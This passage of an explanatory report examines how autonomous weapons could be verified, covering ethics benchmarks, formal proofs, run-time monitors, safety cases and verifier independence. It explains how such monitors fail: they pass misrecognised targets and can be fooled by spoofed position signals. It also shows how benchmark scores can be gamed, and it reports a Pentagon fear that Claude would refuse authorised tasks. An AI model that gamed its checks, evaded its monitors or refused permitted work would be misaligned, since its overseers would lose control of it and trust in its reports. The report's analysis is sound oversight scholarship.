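Arkin replies that the fair comparison is with real soldiers, who sometimes commit crimes out of fear, anger or revenge. A machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire for longer when a target is doubtful. Testers could examine part of this claim by putting human crews and the governor through the same few hundred simulated scenes and comparing their errors. The result would depend heavily on which scenes they chose. The test would also miss atrocities, because soldiers who know they are being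 watched are unlikely to commit any, even in a simulator.

### DARPA's attempt at an ethics benchmark

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is paying for research into how to measure such behaviour. DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes a programme to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military scenarios and the readiness of autonomous systems to handle them. The programme isn't developing weapons. Its intended users include operational testers. A group of advisers on ethics, law and society guides the researchers.

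DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. Arizona State University shares one with the University of New South Wales, according to its article *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Another, worth $8 million, went to COVAR, a Virginia company, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*.

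Arkin and Wagner's paper describes one approach in some detail. DARPA funded it, and their two co-authors work for Lockheed Martin, a large weapons manufacturer. The paper starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically, which nobody can prove directly, and divides it into claims about the five principles. It keeps dividing these until each claim can be checked against something observable, such as what the weapon's sensors detected or what it selected to attack.

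The evidence comes partly from simulation. A computer generates many variants of a mission, such as the one with the convoy and the hospital, and records what the weapon does in each. Arkin and colleagues combine these results with two scores they set before the simulation starts, one for the difficulty of the mission and one for the weapon's ethical capability. The capability score draws on documents about the weapon's design and earlier testing. They don't give the formula for combining the three, so it isn't clear how far a well-documented design could make up for bad behaviour in the simulator.

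The result is a readiness level for each principle. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, and one means minimal legal compliance "as defined by a JAG lawyer" (a military lawyer). Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that baseline. The weapon can also earn letters for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. An A, for example, stands for "double intention", the principle that an attacker should try to reduce civilian harm and accept some sacrifice to do so. A C stands for assurance about *jus ad bellum*, the justice of going to war, though it is hard to see how a weapon could demonstrate that.

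Under this scheme, a lawyer still sets the legal pass mark, as in a weapons review. The benchmark could make the lawyer's decision more consistent and easier to inspect. But it can't make a vague rule precise, and whoever writes the benchmark can easily change the rule by accident. Arkin and colleagues, for example, summarise proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, whereas the legal rule compares civilian harm with military advantage. A munition that destroyed a tank of little military value with the smallest warhead that would work might satisfy their summary but still break the law if it also killed a family.

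Commanders may also read too much into a single number. A munition might reach level two in simulated desert missions and then go to a unit in a town. The West Point cadets deferred to advice more readily when researchers described its source as extensively tested, and an official ethics score could have a similar effect.

DARPA doesn't appear to have published any scores for an actual weapon, and Arkin and colleagues report none. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme in two phases, so contracts that began in late 2024 should finish around the end of 2026. He compares its aim to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale from the 1970s for how mature a technology is. An ethics scale needs the same kind of agreement about cases like the farmhouse that engineers can usually reach about whether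 a prototype has flown.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

The GAO survey of ten AI projects mentioned earlier gives some evidence on whether projects require compliance at all. Each project came from a different part of the Pentagon, and one was for automatic target recognition. GAO asked about the six "Responsible AI" tenets, which put the five ethical principles into practice in areas such as governance, requirements and testing.

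Four officials had said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, but the other seven said someone would.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs hadn't. Those four projects don't necessarily have fewer risks, because their teams may not have looked for them. Not all the projects were weapons, and a missing requirement matters much less in a program that sorts documents than in one that picks targets. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

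The Pentagon has also not finished carrying out its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Of the plan's 64 efforts, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division that leads the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the audit, adds that the ten were supposed to include an AI ethicist. It also mentions an Air Force complaint that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. If that is right, testers would have trouble judging whether those models are traceable.

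A council that coordinates responsible AI across the Pentagon didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In the 2022 plan, the Department of Defense told the council to formalise its role in a charter, but four years later it still had none. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists uneven interpretation of the guidance among the problems the council is meant to resolve. If the Navy and the Army read "equitable" differently, the same munition could pass testing in one service and fail in the other.

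The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported. Officials at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Hegseth argued in a January speech that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. For the munition, responsibility and effectiveness overlap a good deal, since attacking a tractor also wastes a warhead, but they conflict in the farmhouse case, where an attack that destroys the tank may be unlawful.

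GAO's survey ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon changed its definition of responsible AI. Under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, the term means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Such constraints could include a software company's ban on using its model in autonomous weapons. If an official reported in 2025 that a project's requirements were aligned with responsible AI, that may not be true under the new definition.

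## What can proofs, run-time monitors and safety cases add?

Suppose the loitering munition must not attack outside its square more than once in 100,000 missions. Testers would need about 300,000 flights without a violation to show this, and they will never get that many. Engineers can also support the claim by proving mathematically that the software obeys the rule, adding a simple device that intervenes before the munition breaks the rule, and setting out all the evidence as an argument for outsiders to check.

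### Proving a rule about the attack area

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets a precisely stated requirement. In model checking, the most popular kind, engineers describe the software as a set of states, and a computer examines every state the software could reach.

Take the rule "never dive at a tank outside the square". In a very small model, the software is searching, confirming a target or diving, and the tank is inside or outside the square. That makes six combinations. The designers have given the software two instructions:

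- if you are searching and see a tank inside the square, start confirming;
- if you are confirming and the next frames show the same tank, dive.

The tank may drive across the boundary at any moment before the dive. The model checker starts with the software searching and the tank inside, lists every state that could come next, and does the same for each new state until there are no more. It soon finds a violation in which the software starts confirming, the tank drives out and the software dives, because the designers had checked the boundary only once. A flight test would reveal this fault only if the tank crossed the boundary in the second or so between the start of confirmation and the dive.

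The designers add another boundary check just before the dive and run the model checker again. This time no sequence of events leads to a dive at a tank outside the boundary, so the rule holds for the model. If the model also includes the state of the radio link, the satellite fix and the abort button, and each of the 2,400 seconds of flight, there are 115,200 combinations, which a computer can still check easily. But each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number, and thirty of them multiply it by about a billion. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists the amount of computation required as a limitation of formal verification for very large systems.

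The proof also depends on what the engineers put in the model. This model leaves out everything after the dive begins, but a real tank keeps moving. If the dive takes seven seconds, a tank at 60 km/h covers 117 metres. The designers might therefore allow dives only at tanks at least 150 metres inside the boundary, which leaves 33 metres for errors in position. A vehicle at 80 km/h would cover 156 metres and could still cross the boundary before impact.

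Engineers must also show that the real code behaves like the model. The proved rule defines "inside" by the munition's own estimate of its position. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that shift that estimate by two kilometres, the munition could attack a village outside the square without breaking the rule.

### Why perception is harder to prove

Decision logic suits formal proof because its designers wrote down the conditions for each decision. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) calls software with explicit reasons for its choices a "rational agent". A proof can refer to those reasons, such as "the tank is inside" or "nobody has pressed abort".

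Nobody has written a precise definition of what a tank looks like in a picture, so engineers train a model to recognise one. According to the British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), engineers expect to trace each software requirement down to the code and back, but with machine learning they often can't do this at the most detailed level.

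Verifiers of neural networks therefore usually prove something narrower, for example that small changes to one picture can't change its label. They give each pixel a range instead of a single value and calculate the range of every number in the network. If part of the network computes 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score for "tank" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change can alter the label.

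These ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, and the excess grows with each layer. When the final scores overlap, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It stops when it has a proof, finds a picture that breaks the rule or runs out of time. Large networks can need far too many cases to check in the time available.

Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that range from 100 parameters to 138 million. The smallest is included only to test the tools. Another, with 275 parameters, helps check the stability of a controller. One for avoiding aircraft collisions has 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, while several image classifiers have two to four million parameters. The largest network,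 also an image classifier, was among the problems in 2025 too (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools tried to check networks of these sizes, but a tool can run out of time on any of them. Both reports call neural network verification an open problem.

Accuracy is a difficulty as well as size. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image recognition. The researchers who proposed them had cut them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make them easier to check. The reduced networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, too few to be useful in a weapon.

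The tools had to prove that changing each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 1/255, a single step of brightness, wouldn't change its label. If every value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible versions has 1,466 digits, so a proof covers far more pictures than any test could. But a person would hardly notice the differences between these versions. The proof wouldn't cover the same tank under mud or a camouflage net, or from another angle, and engineers would need a new proof for the next picture.

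Kaulen and colleagues explain that one team's method can handle larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The tools can also give incorrect answers, for which the competition deducts 150 points, while a correct answer earns 10. Some errors occur because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. The tool that came second in 2026 was new, and its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Anyone relying on a proof for a weapon would be wise to repeat it with a different tool.

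### Proofs about ethical choices

Arkin's ethical governor consists of explicit rules, so engineers could apply model checking to it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied it to a related design in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). In that design, a "consequence engine" predicts the likely outcomes of the actions open to a robot, and the robot then selects one using safety and ethical rules. The researchers extended an existing verification method to check that the robot takes the most ethical option. They also developed a language for describing such engines so that a model checker can examine them, according to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025).

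In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied software that ranks whole plans by ethical principles. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), they showed that it is possible to prove that such software picks the most ethical plan available under a specified policy.

Suppose the munition's motor fails and it can glide to a road, a field of cattle or a farmyard. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, then damage to property. A model checker can go through every combination of beliefs the software might have about the three places and confirm that the software never chooses the farmyard when it believes people are there and the road is empty.

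The proof is a real result, but it relies on a ranking that a person chose, plans that engineers listed, and beliefs that came from the camera. If the camera misses two children in the farmyard, the munition may land on them even though the proof is correct.

Later work by Ghosh and Smith, which *Formal Raising* also describes, goes a little further by allowing for changing surroundings and several agents. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft. Software that learns its own ethical principles is harder to verify, whether by proof or by testing. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that formally verifying a complete, complex system in full is probably unrealistic, but that proofs can provide "some evidence".

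### How a run-time monitor takes over

Engineers use run-time assurance when they can't fully verify the main controller. They add a simple monitor that overrides the controller when it is about to break a limit. In one common version, the Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller then takes over.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the monitor must apply the brakes before the car gets closer to the wall than that. In general, a state is safe only if the backup can still keep the system within its limits when it takes over in that state.

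For the munition, the limit could be the edge of the square and the backup a turn followed by circling. Several times a second, the monitor would:

1. read the munition's position, speed and direction;
2. calculate where it would go if the backup took over at the next check;
3. pass on the main software's command if that path stays inside the square;
4. otherwise ignore the command, turn the munition away and circle until it is well inside.

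At 30 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the munition turns in a circle with a radius of about 92 metres. A reaction time of half a second adds 15 metres, and the designers allow another 20 for position errors. A munition flying straight at the boundary in calm air must therefore start turning 127 metres away. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it needs about 185 metres. If the designers left out the wind, the munition could end up 58 metres outside the boundary even though the monitor worked as they intended. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model used to derive them.

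The F-16 fighter has a working system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which the pilot is the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue shows that a monitor can work when the main controller has failed completely, though a single case can't establish a success rate.

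If a monitor acts too late, the aircraft crashes, but if it often acts too early, it interrupts safe low flying and pilots may switch it off.

A monitor is particularly useful for a weapon whose software changes every two weeks. The monitor's safety calculation doesn't depend on how the main software works, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof each time the developer retrains the recognition model. They must still ensure that an update can't alter or slow down the monitor, for instance by running it on a separate chip. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, a monitor also lets testers try riskier behaviour, but it needs its own testing, and the safety limits may be hard to define.

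### What a monitor can't recognise

The munition's monitor can enforce a height or area limit because an altimeter, a satellite receiver and a stored map supply nearly everything it needs. It could also enforce the forty-minute limit or block attacks near mapped hospitals. Most run-time filters for vehicles also check physical constraints, such as collisions and road boundaries, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's own filter also checks whether a vehicle can still complete its route and stay out of restricted areas.

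If the recognition model labels a school bus as an armoured vehicle, the monitor receives "armoured vehicle, 600 metres inside the boundary, 12 minutes left". Every limit is satisfied, so the monitor allows the attack. To stop the attack, the monitor would have to recognise the bus itself. With the same model, it would make the same mistake. A separate model small enough to verify would probably recognise less than the main one. A larger model might do better, but then nobody could prove that the monitor works.

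The thermal camera and the matching-frames rule from earlier examples would catch some of these errors, but they would miss the error if a bus looked like an armoured vehicle in every frame from both cameras.

Some weapons have no obviously safe fallback. A munition that aborts its attack still has to come down somewhere. If a Phalanx gun holds its fire, a missile may sink the ship, but if it fires, it may hit a friendly aircraft. A monitor can't choose correctly unless it can identify what the radar has detected.

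### A safety case for the area limit

A proof covers the model, a monitor covers certain limits, and flight tests cover certain conditions. A safety case combines this evidence into an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its author divides a main claim into smaller ones and explains what evidence supports each. American documents often use the broader term "assurance case".

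A short case for the munition might start with the claim that it won't attack outside its square when the battalion uses it over farmland:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The software never starts a dive at a tank less than 150 metres inside the boundary | Model checking, and a review comparing the code with the model | The code differs from the model |
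| If the software does so anyway, the monitor blocks the dive | A proof of the monitor's logic, and 299 deliberately wrong commands, all blocked | A fault affects both the software and the monitor |
| **The munition's estimate of the tank's position is wrong by no more than 33 metres (weakest step)** | 59 flights under jamming and false satellite signals, all within the limit | The enemy uses a kind of interference that the testers didn't try |
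| The operator enters the right square | Trials in which tired soldiers enter coordinates from written orders | Two places on the order have similar names |
| Troops receive the version that the engineers checked | Software records, and a check at every start | Somebody installs an update without recording it |

The position estimate is the weakest step for two reasons. The flights show with 95% confidence that the error stays within the limit at least 95% of the time, but only under the interference the testers produced, and the enemy will choose its own. The software and the monitor also rely on the same position estimate. If it is wrong, both will approve the same bad dive, so the monitor gives no protection against this error.

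Setting out the argument in one place makes this problem easier to see than five separate reports would. The designers could give the monitor its own position estimate, perhaps from matching images of the ground to stored pictures, and have it block attacks when that estimate disagrees with the one the weapon uses.

Doubts in the argument also add up. The table gives no evidence for the position, the operator's entry or the software version. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, they can be only 86% sure of all three. In practice, many doubts are matters of judgement, and the Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case can be hard to assess.

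### British and American practice

In Britain, JSP 936 requires teams to analyse any safety risks specific to AI and include them in the wider safety case. Where appropriate, they must also show that they comply with the defence standards for whole-system safety (Def Stan 00-056) and software (Def Stan 00-055). They must keep separate data for a separate team to use in verifying the model, and demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs outside its intended conditions. Ministry of Defence guidance (2026) links safety case reports, where they apply, to the approval points in a purchase.

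The cover note to JSP 936, however, describes it as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

Britain's military air safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, accepts in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that the safety risks of AI may be difficult to quantify in a safety case, and that testing AI in every foreseeable condition is infeasible. The guidance recommends models that stay fixed after training, and conventional monitors that limit what the whole system can do. For uncrewed aircraft, the amount of scrutiny depends on the risk to life. The guidance concentrates on AI that affects how an aircraft flies, so a British munition with a good safety case for its flight controls could still need separate evidence about whether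 it can tell a bus from a tank.

The US guidebook recommends assurance cases, formal verification and run-time assurance, but it isn't binding. American weapons programmes traditionally follow a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882. Engineers list the hazards, rate how severe and likely each one is, and reduce the risks. An official then accepts whatever risk remains. This process can produce much of the same evidence as a safety case. The main difference is that whoever writes a British safety case must also explain why the evidence, taken together, is enough.

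### Arguing for approval

Critics of safety cases object that this duty to persuade is dangerous. A manufacturer that wants to sell the munition, or a programme office that wants to field it, starts from the conclusion that it is safe, looks for supporting evidence, and is unlikely to spend months trying to prove that conclusion false.

The best-known British example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. His review led to the creation of the Military Aviation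 Authority.

Defenders reply that a safety case needs an independent reviewer whose job is to attack it. The Department of Defense's guidebook tells authors to record and answer "defeaters", meaning reasons a claim might be false. But authors tend to think of defeaters they can answer, so the reviewer needs to make a separate list.

A reviewer of the munition could start with its position estimate. The reviewer's team could shift the satellite signal by one metre per second instead of jamming it. The munition would never detect a jump, but after ten minutes its estimate would be 600 metres out. If it then attacked a target outside the square, the main claim would be false, even if the proof of the software was sound. The reviewer could also rerun the model checker and look for events that the engineers had left out, such as an operator changing the square in mid-flight.

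The defence company QinetiQ was an outside adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the work without properly reading it. A reviewer of the munition's safety case therefore needs not only independence from the people who wrote it, but also enough time, expertise and access to look for flaws in the argument.

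## What does a verifier need in order to be independent?

Engineers usually call a verifier independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. These criteria come from IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for verification and validation, last revised in its 2024 edition (IEEE 2025). *Definition of IV&V*, a short explanation from Malaysia's digital government department (JDN), uses the same criteria. According to the National Academies, the aim is to let verifiers work without interference or restraint.

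The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a verifier needs each kind of independence. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe. But Boeing employees did part of the checking, under a programme that Congress requires the FAA to run, which delegates some certification work to manufacturers.

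### What goes wrong without it

A technically independent verifier uses people who didn't build the system and who work out for themselves how it could fail. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a mistake by the program within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. A checker who accepts the four-second assumption will calculate correctly from it and wrongly confirm that the design is safe. Testers of the loitering munition could make the same mistake if they reused the developer's labels, which count burnt-out tanks as tanks.

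Managerial independence means verifiers choose what to examine and report what they find without needing the developer's permission. A House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Working for the government rather than Boeing didn't protect the experts' conclusions from their own managers.

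Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the verifier's pay or budget. Boeing paid the employees who did the delegated work, and it stood to lose money if they delayed the aircraft. Good Morning America reported that critics of delegation called this a conflict of interest. A small budget can also weaken the result, even if nobody threatens the verifier. If a munition passes all of 22 test flights, the verifier can be 90% confident that its reliability is at least 0.90. If the office buying the munition can pay for only 15 flights, a perfect score gives only 79% confidence. The National Academies warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks when they should be increasing them.

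Delegation also has defenders, including a panel of outside safety experts who judged the FAA's process effective and opposed dismantling it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The harshest findings came from a report by the House committee's majority staff, as the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) acknowledges. A regulator can't hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the maker's staff know the design best. Delegation can work if the regulator keeps enough expertise to notice when the maker is wrong, but the FAA didn't notice in time with the 737 MAX. The committee's chairman called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", meaning it had passed verification but failed validation.

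### Seven requirements

For an AI-enabled weapon, a verifier also needs to see the model, the training data and the logs of every trial, including those that went badly. If the maker flew the munition 60 times and handed over records of only the best 22 flights, the verifier would see a perfect score. Without the training data, the verifier can't tell whether its own test pictures are new to the model.

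The verifier also needs test data that the developer has never seen, and it has to limit how often it reveals a score. Suppose the developer submits 20 versions of the recognition model, each of which finds 80% of tanks on average, and the hidden dataset contains 100 tanks. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will probably find about 87 by luck. The developer could then advertise that version's score even though it is no better than the other 19.

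Whoever chooses the test scenarios can largely determine the result. If the munition performs badly over woodland, its maker could leave woodland out of the tests and truthfully report a high score. The verifier must be free to add woodland scenarios, and to do so late enough that nobody can prepare the munition for one particular wood.

Access is of little use to a verifier without experts, test ranges and computers. For example, to find out how much chance affects the training of the munition's model, the verifier's staff would have to train it several times on the same data and compare the results. If they can't afford the computing, they have to rely on what the developer tells them. A verifier with no specialists of its own will also tend to accept the developer's explanation of each failure.

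The head of a verification office needs protection from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, and the office needs protection from budget cuts made for the same reason. A fixed term helps, as does a budget that the weapons' buyers don't control. Complete protection would also shield a verifier that is incompetent or needlessly slow. A reasonable compromise is to let a senior official remove the head but require that official to explain the decision publicly.

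A duty to publish lets outsiders check the verifier's reasoning and makes bad results harder to hide. The duty has to cover good and bad results alike. If the verifier can choose what to publish, readers who see no report can't tell whether a weapon passed, failed or was never tested.

Finally, the decision to buy or field the weapon must wait for the verifier's finding. The F-35's test report, for example, came too late to change much. Because troops may need the weapon urgently, the verifier should have a deadline, and a named official should be able to approve emergency use. Requiring officials to wait would not give the verifier a veto, and there is a good case for leaving the final decision to officials who answer to voters.

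### Data rights, trade secrets and classification

Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the government's rights to a weapon's software depend largely on who paid to develop it. The government can usually use and share the software freely if it paid for everything, but may get only what the licence allows if the maker paid. Many drone makers now develop products with their own money and sell them finished, so the Army has to buy access for testers explicitly. It will get the best price while several companies are still competing for the contract, and if it waits, it may face a negotiation like the one that delayed Air Force testers by a year.

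Makers have good reason to guard a munition's recognition model, because someone could copy all of it onto a small drive, and some of the people who help the government run tests work for other contractors. The verifier also has to protect its test pictures, which lose their value once the maker sees them. One solution is a secure computer that neither party controls alone. The maker loads the model, the verifier loads the pictures, and only the results come out. This works for scoring, but a verifier who wants to know why the model mistook a bus for a tank has to look inside it, and then the maker must rely on confidentiality agreements and penalties.

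Classification is harder to get around. If a public report revealed that the munition can't detect tanks under nets in snow, an enemy would use nets to hide its tanks. But the government can also use secrecy to hide a failure, particularly if the officials who classify the report work for the department that bought the weapon. The verifier could give the full report to everyone who takes part in the decision, including the relevant committees of Congress, and publish a shorter one. The public version could include the number of flights and wrong attacks, and whether the testing was adequate, without naming the conditions that defeat the weapon. Outside experts would know that a problem exists but couldn't check its cause.

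### Six possible verifiers

The table compares who might verify the munition, assuming the Pentagon treats it as a major programme and uses the ordinary route, not the alternative test pathway.

| Requirement | Maker | Buying office | Service test agency | Test office | Legislature's auditor (GAO) | Foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model, data and logs | Full | By contract | By contract | Whatever the Pentagon holds | Mostly what the Pentagon holds | By treaty |
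| Test data the maker hasn't seen | No | Possible | Yes | Through the agency | No | Only if the host agrees |
| Choice of scenarios | In its own tests | In developmental tests | Plans them | Approves the plan | No | No |
| Experts, ranges, computing | Experts and computing | Some of each | Ranges and troops | Some experts | Some experts | Own experts |
| Protection from reprisal | No | No | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong |
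| Duty to publish | No | No | No | To Congress, partly unclassified | Publishes most reports | By treaty |
| Decision must wait | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

GAO has the best protection of the American candidates. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term, although Congress could also cut GAO's budget. But GAO reviews other people's tests and doesn't fly weapons itself. If no tester has ever flown the munition over woodland, GAO can report that but can't run the missing test.

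A service test agency has soldiers, aircraft and ranges, but its commander answers to the chief of the service that wants the weapon. The test office is better protected because it is outside the services, but it depends on those agencies for nearly all its data.

The agency flies the trials, the test office approves the plan and GAO audits both. These bodies are only partly independent, but they can make up for each other's weaknesses. They give much less protection if they all rely on the same evidence. If the contract denies the Army the training data, none of the three is likely to see it, and all three may approve a munition that has learned to recognise sand instead of its targets.

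### When the maker says no

Makers normally have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, but in 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with a maker that insisted its product wasn't good enough.

The American company Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude, a large language model, under terms that prohibited its use in lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

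Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He later publicly accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to the ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Amodei had said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

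The two sides didn't dispute that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies check a new version of Claude before the Pentagon uses it. They test its security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, and it can't alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and a good verifier would want to keep test questions secret from the maker.

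The courts ruled on the Pentagon's retaliation and its purchasing powers, but neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. In August the California court held that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label by two votes to one, under a different law that doesn't require a hostile motive. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny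 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

A maker's warning deserves some weight, because the maker has seen its model fail more often than anyone else has and loses sales by speaking up. Michael, however, accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. Whatever the company's motive, its refusal to sell isn't a test result. Neither side appears to have published a trial of Claude choosing targets, and the Department of Defense manual has no procedure for testing generative AI, so there was no agreed test to settle the question. The ban also wouldn't stop the Pentagon from buying a less reliable model from a company with fewer scruples.

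The Pentagon isn't an independent judge either, because Michael negotiated for it and his office oversees developmental testing and the choice of minimum thresholds for autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, one of the appeal judges called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity may be a reason to distrust Claude's maker, but it is also a reason to doubt that testing could show that such a model will choose targets safely. The maker would be more useful as a source of evidence than as a gatekeeper. A contract could require it to disclose all the serious failures it knows about, so that independent testers can try to reproduce them.

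### Could one country verify another's weapons?

Autonomy is harder for arms inspectors to check than the number of missiles or the size of their launchers, because it may depend on a few lines of software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) examines how to verify a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. A drone that already finds and tracks targets might need only a software switch to start attacking them without permission. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that inspectors could hardly ever prove that no such option exists, and that no government would let them look closely enough to try.

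Even if inspectors read all the code in a drone, its owner could install different code the next day. The inspectors would also have learned how the drone recognises targets, and their own government could use that knowledge to hide its tanks.

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of a scientists' group that campaigns for robot arms control, therefore proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their system would work like this:

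1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device with a publicly known design calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record, and it reveals nothing about what the record contains.
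3. The console sends the hash to a similar device on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. The government keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically and collect only the hashes and times.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that a weapon attacked by itself, the organisation asks for the record, recalculates the hash and compares the two.

If the console logged the order at 14:03:07 and the weapon fired at 14:03:09, the times are consistent with a human command, but if it fired at 14:03:05, it fired before the order. The government also has to hand over the hash before it knows which attacks will cause an outcry, so it can't safely rewrite a record later.

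The proposal protects secrets well, but a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the attack. It doesn't show that the operator understood the picture or had time to think, and the records of an operator who approves every suggestion would still pass the check. Inspectors also need the entire record to check a single hash, so a government that wants to reveal only part of it would have to hash each part separately. A loitering munition destroys its own device when it explodes, which leaves only the one on the console. Every remotely operated weapon would also have to be on a register, which would be difficult when countries build small drones by the million.

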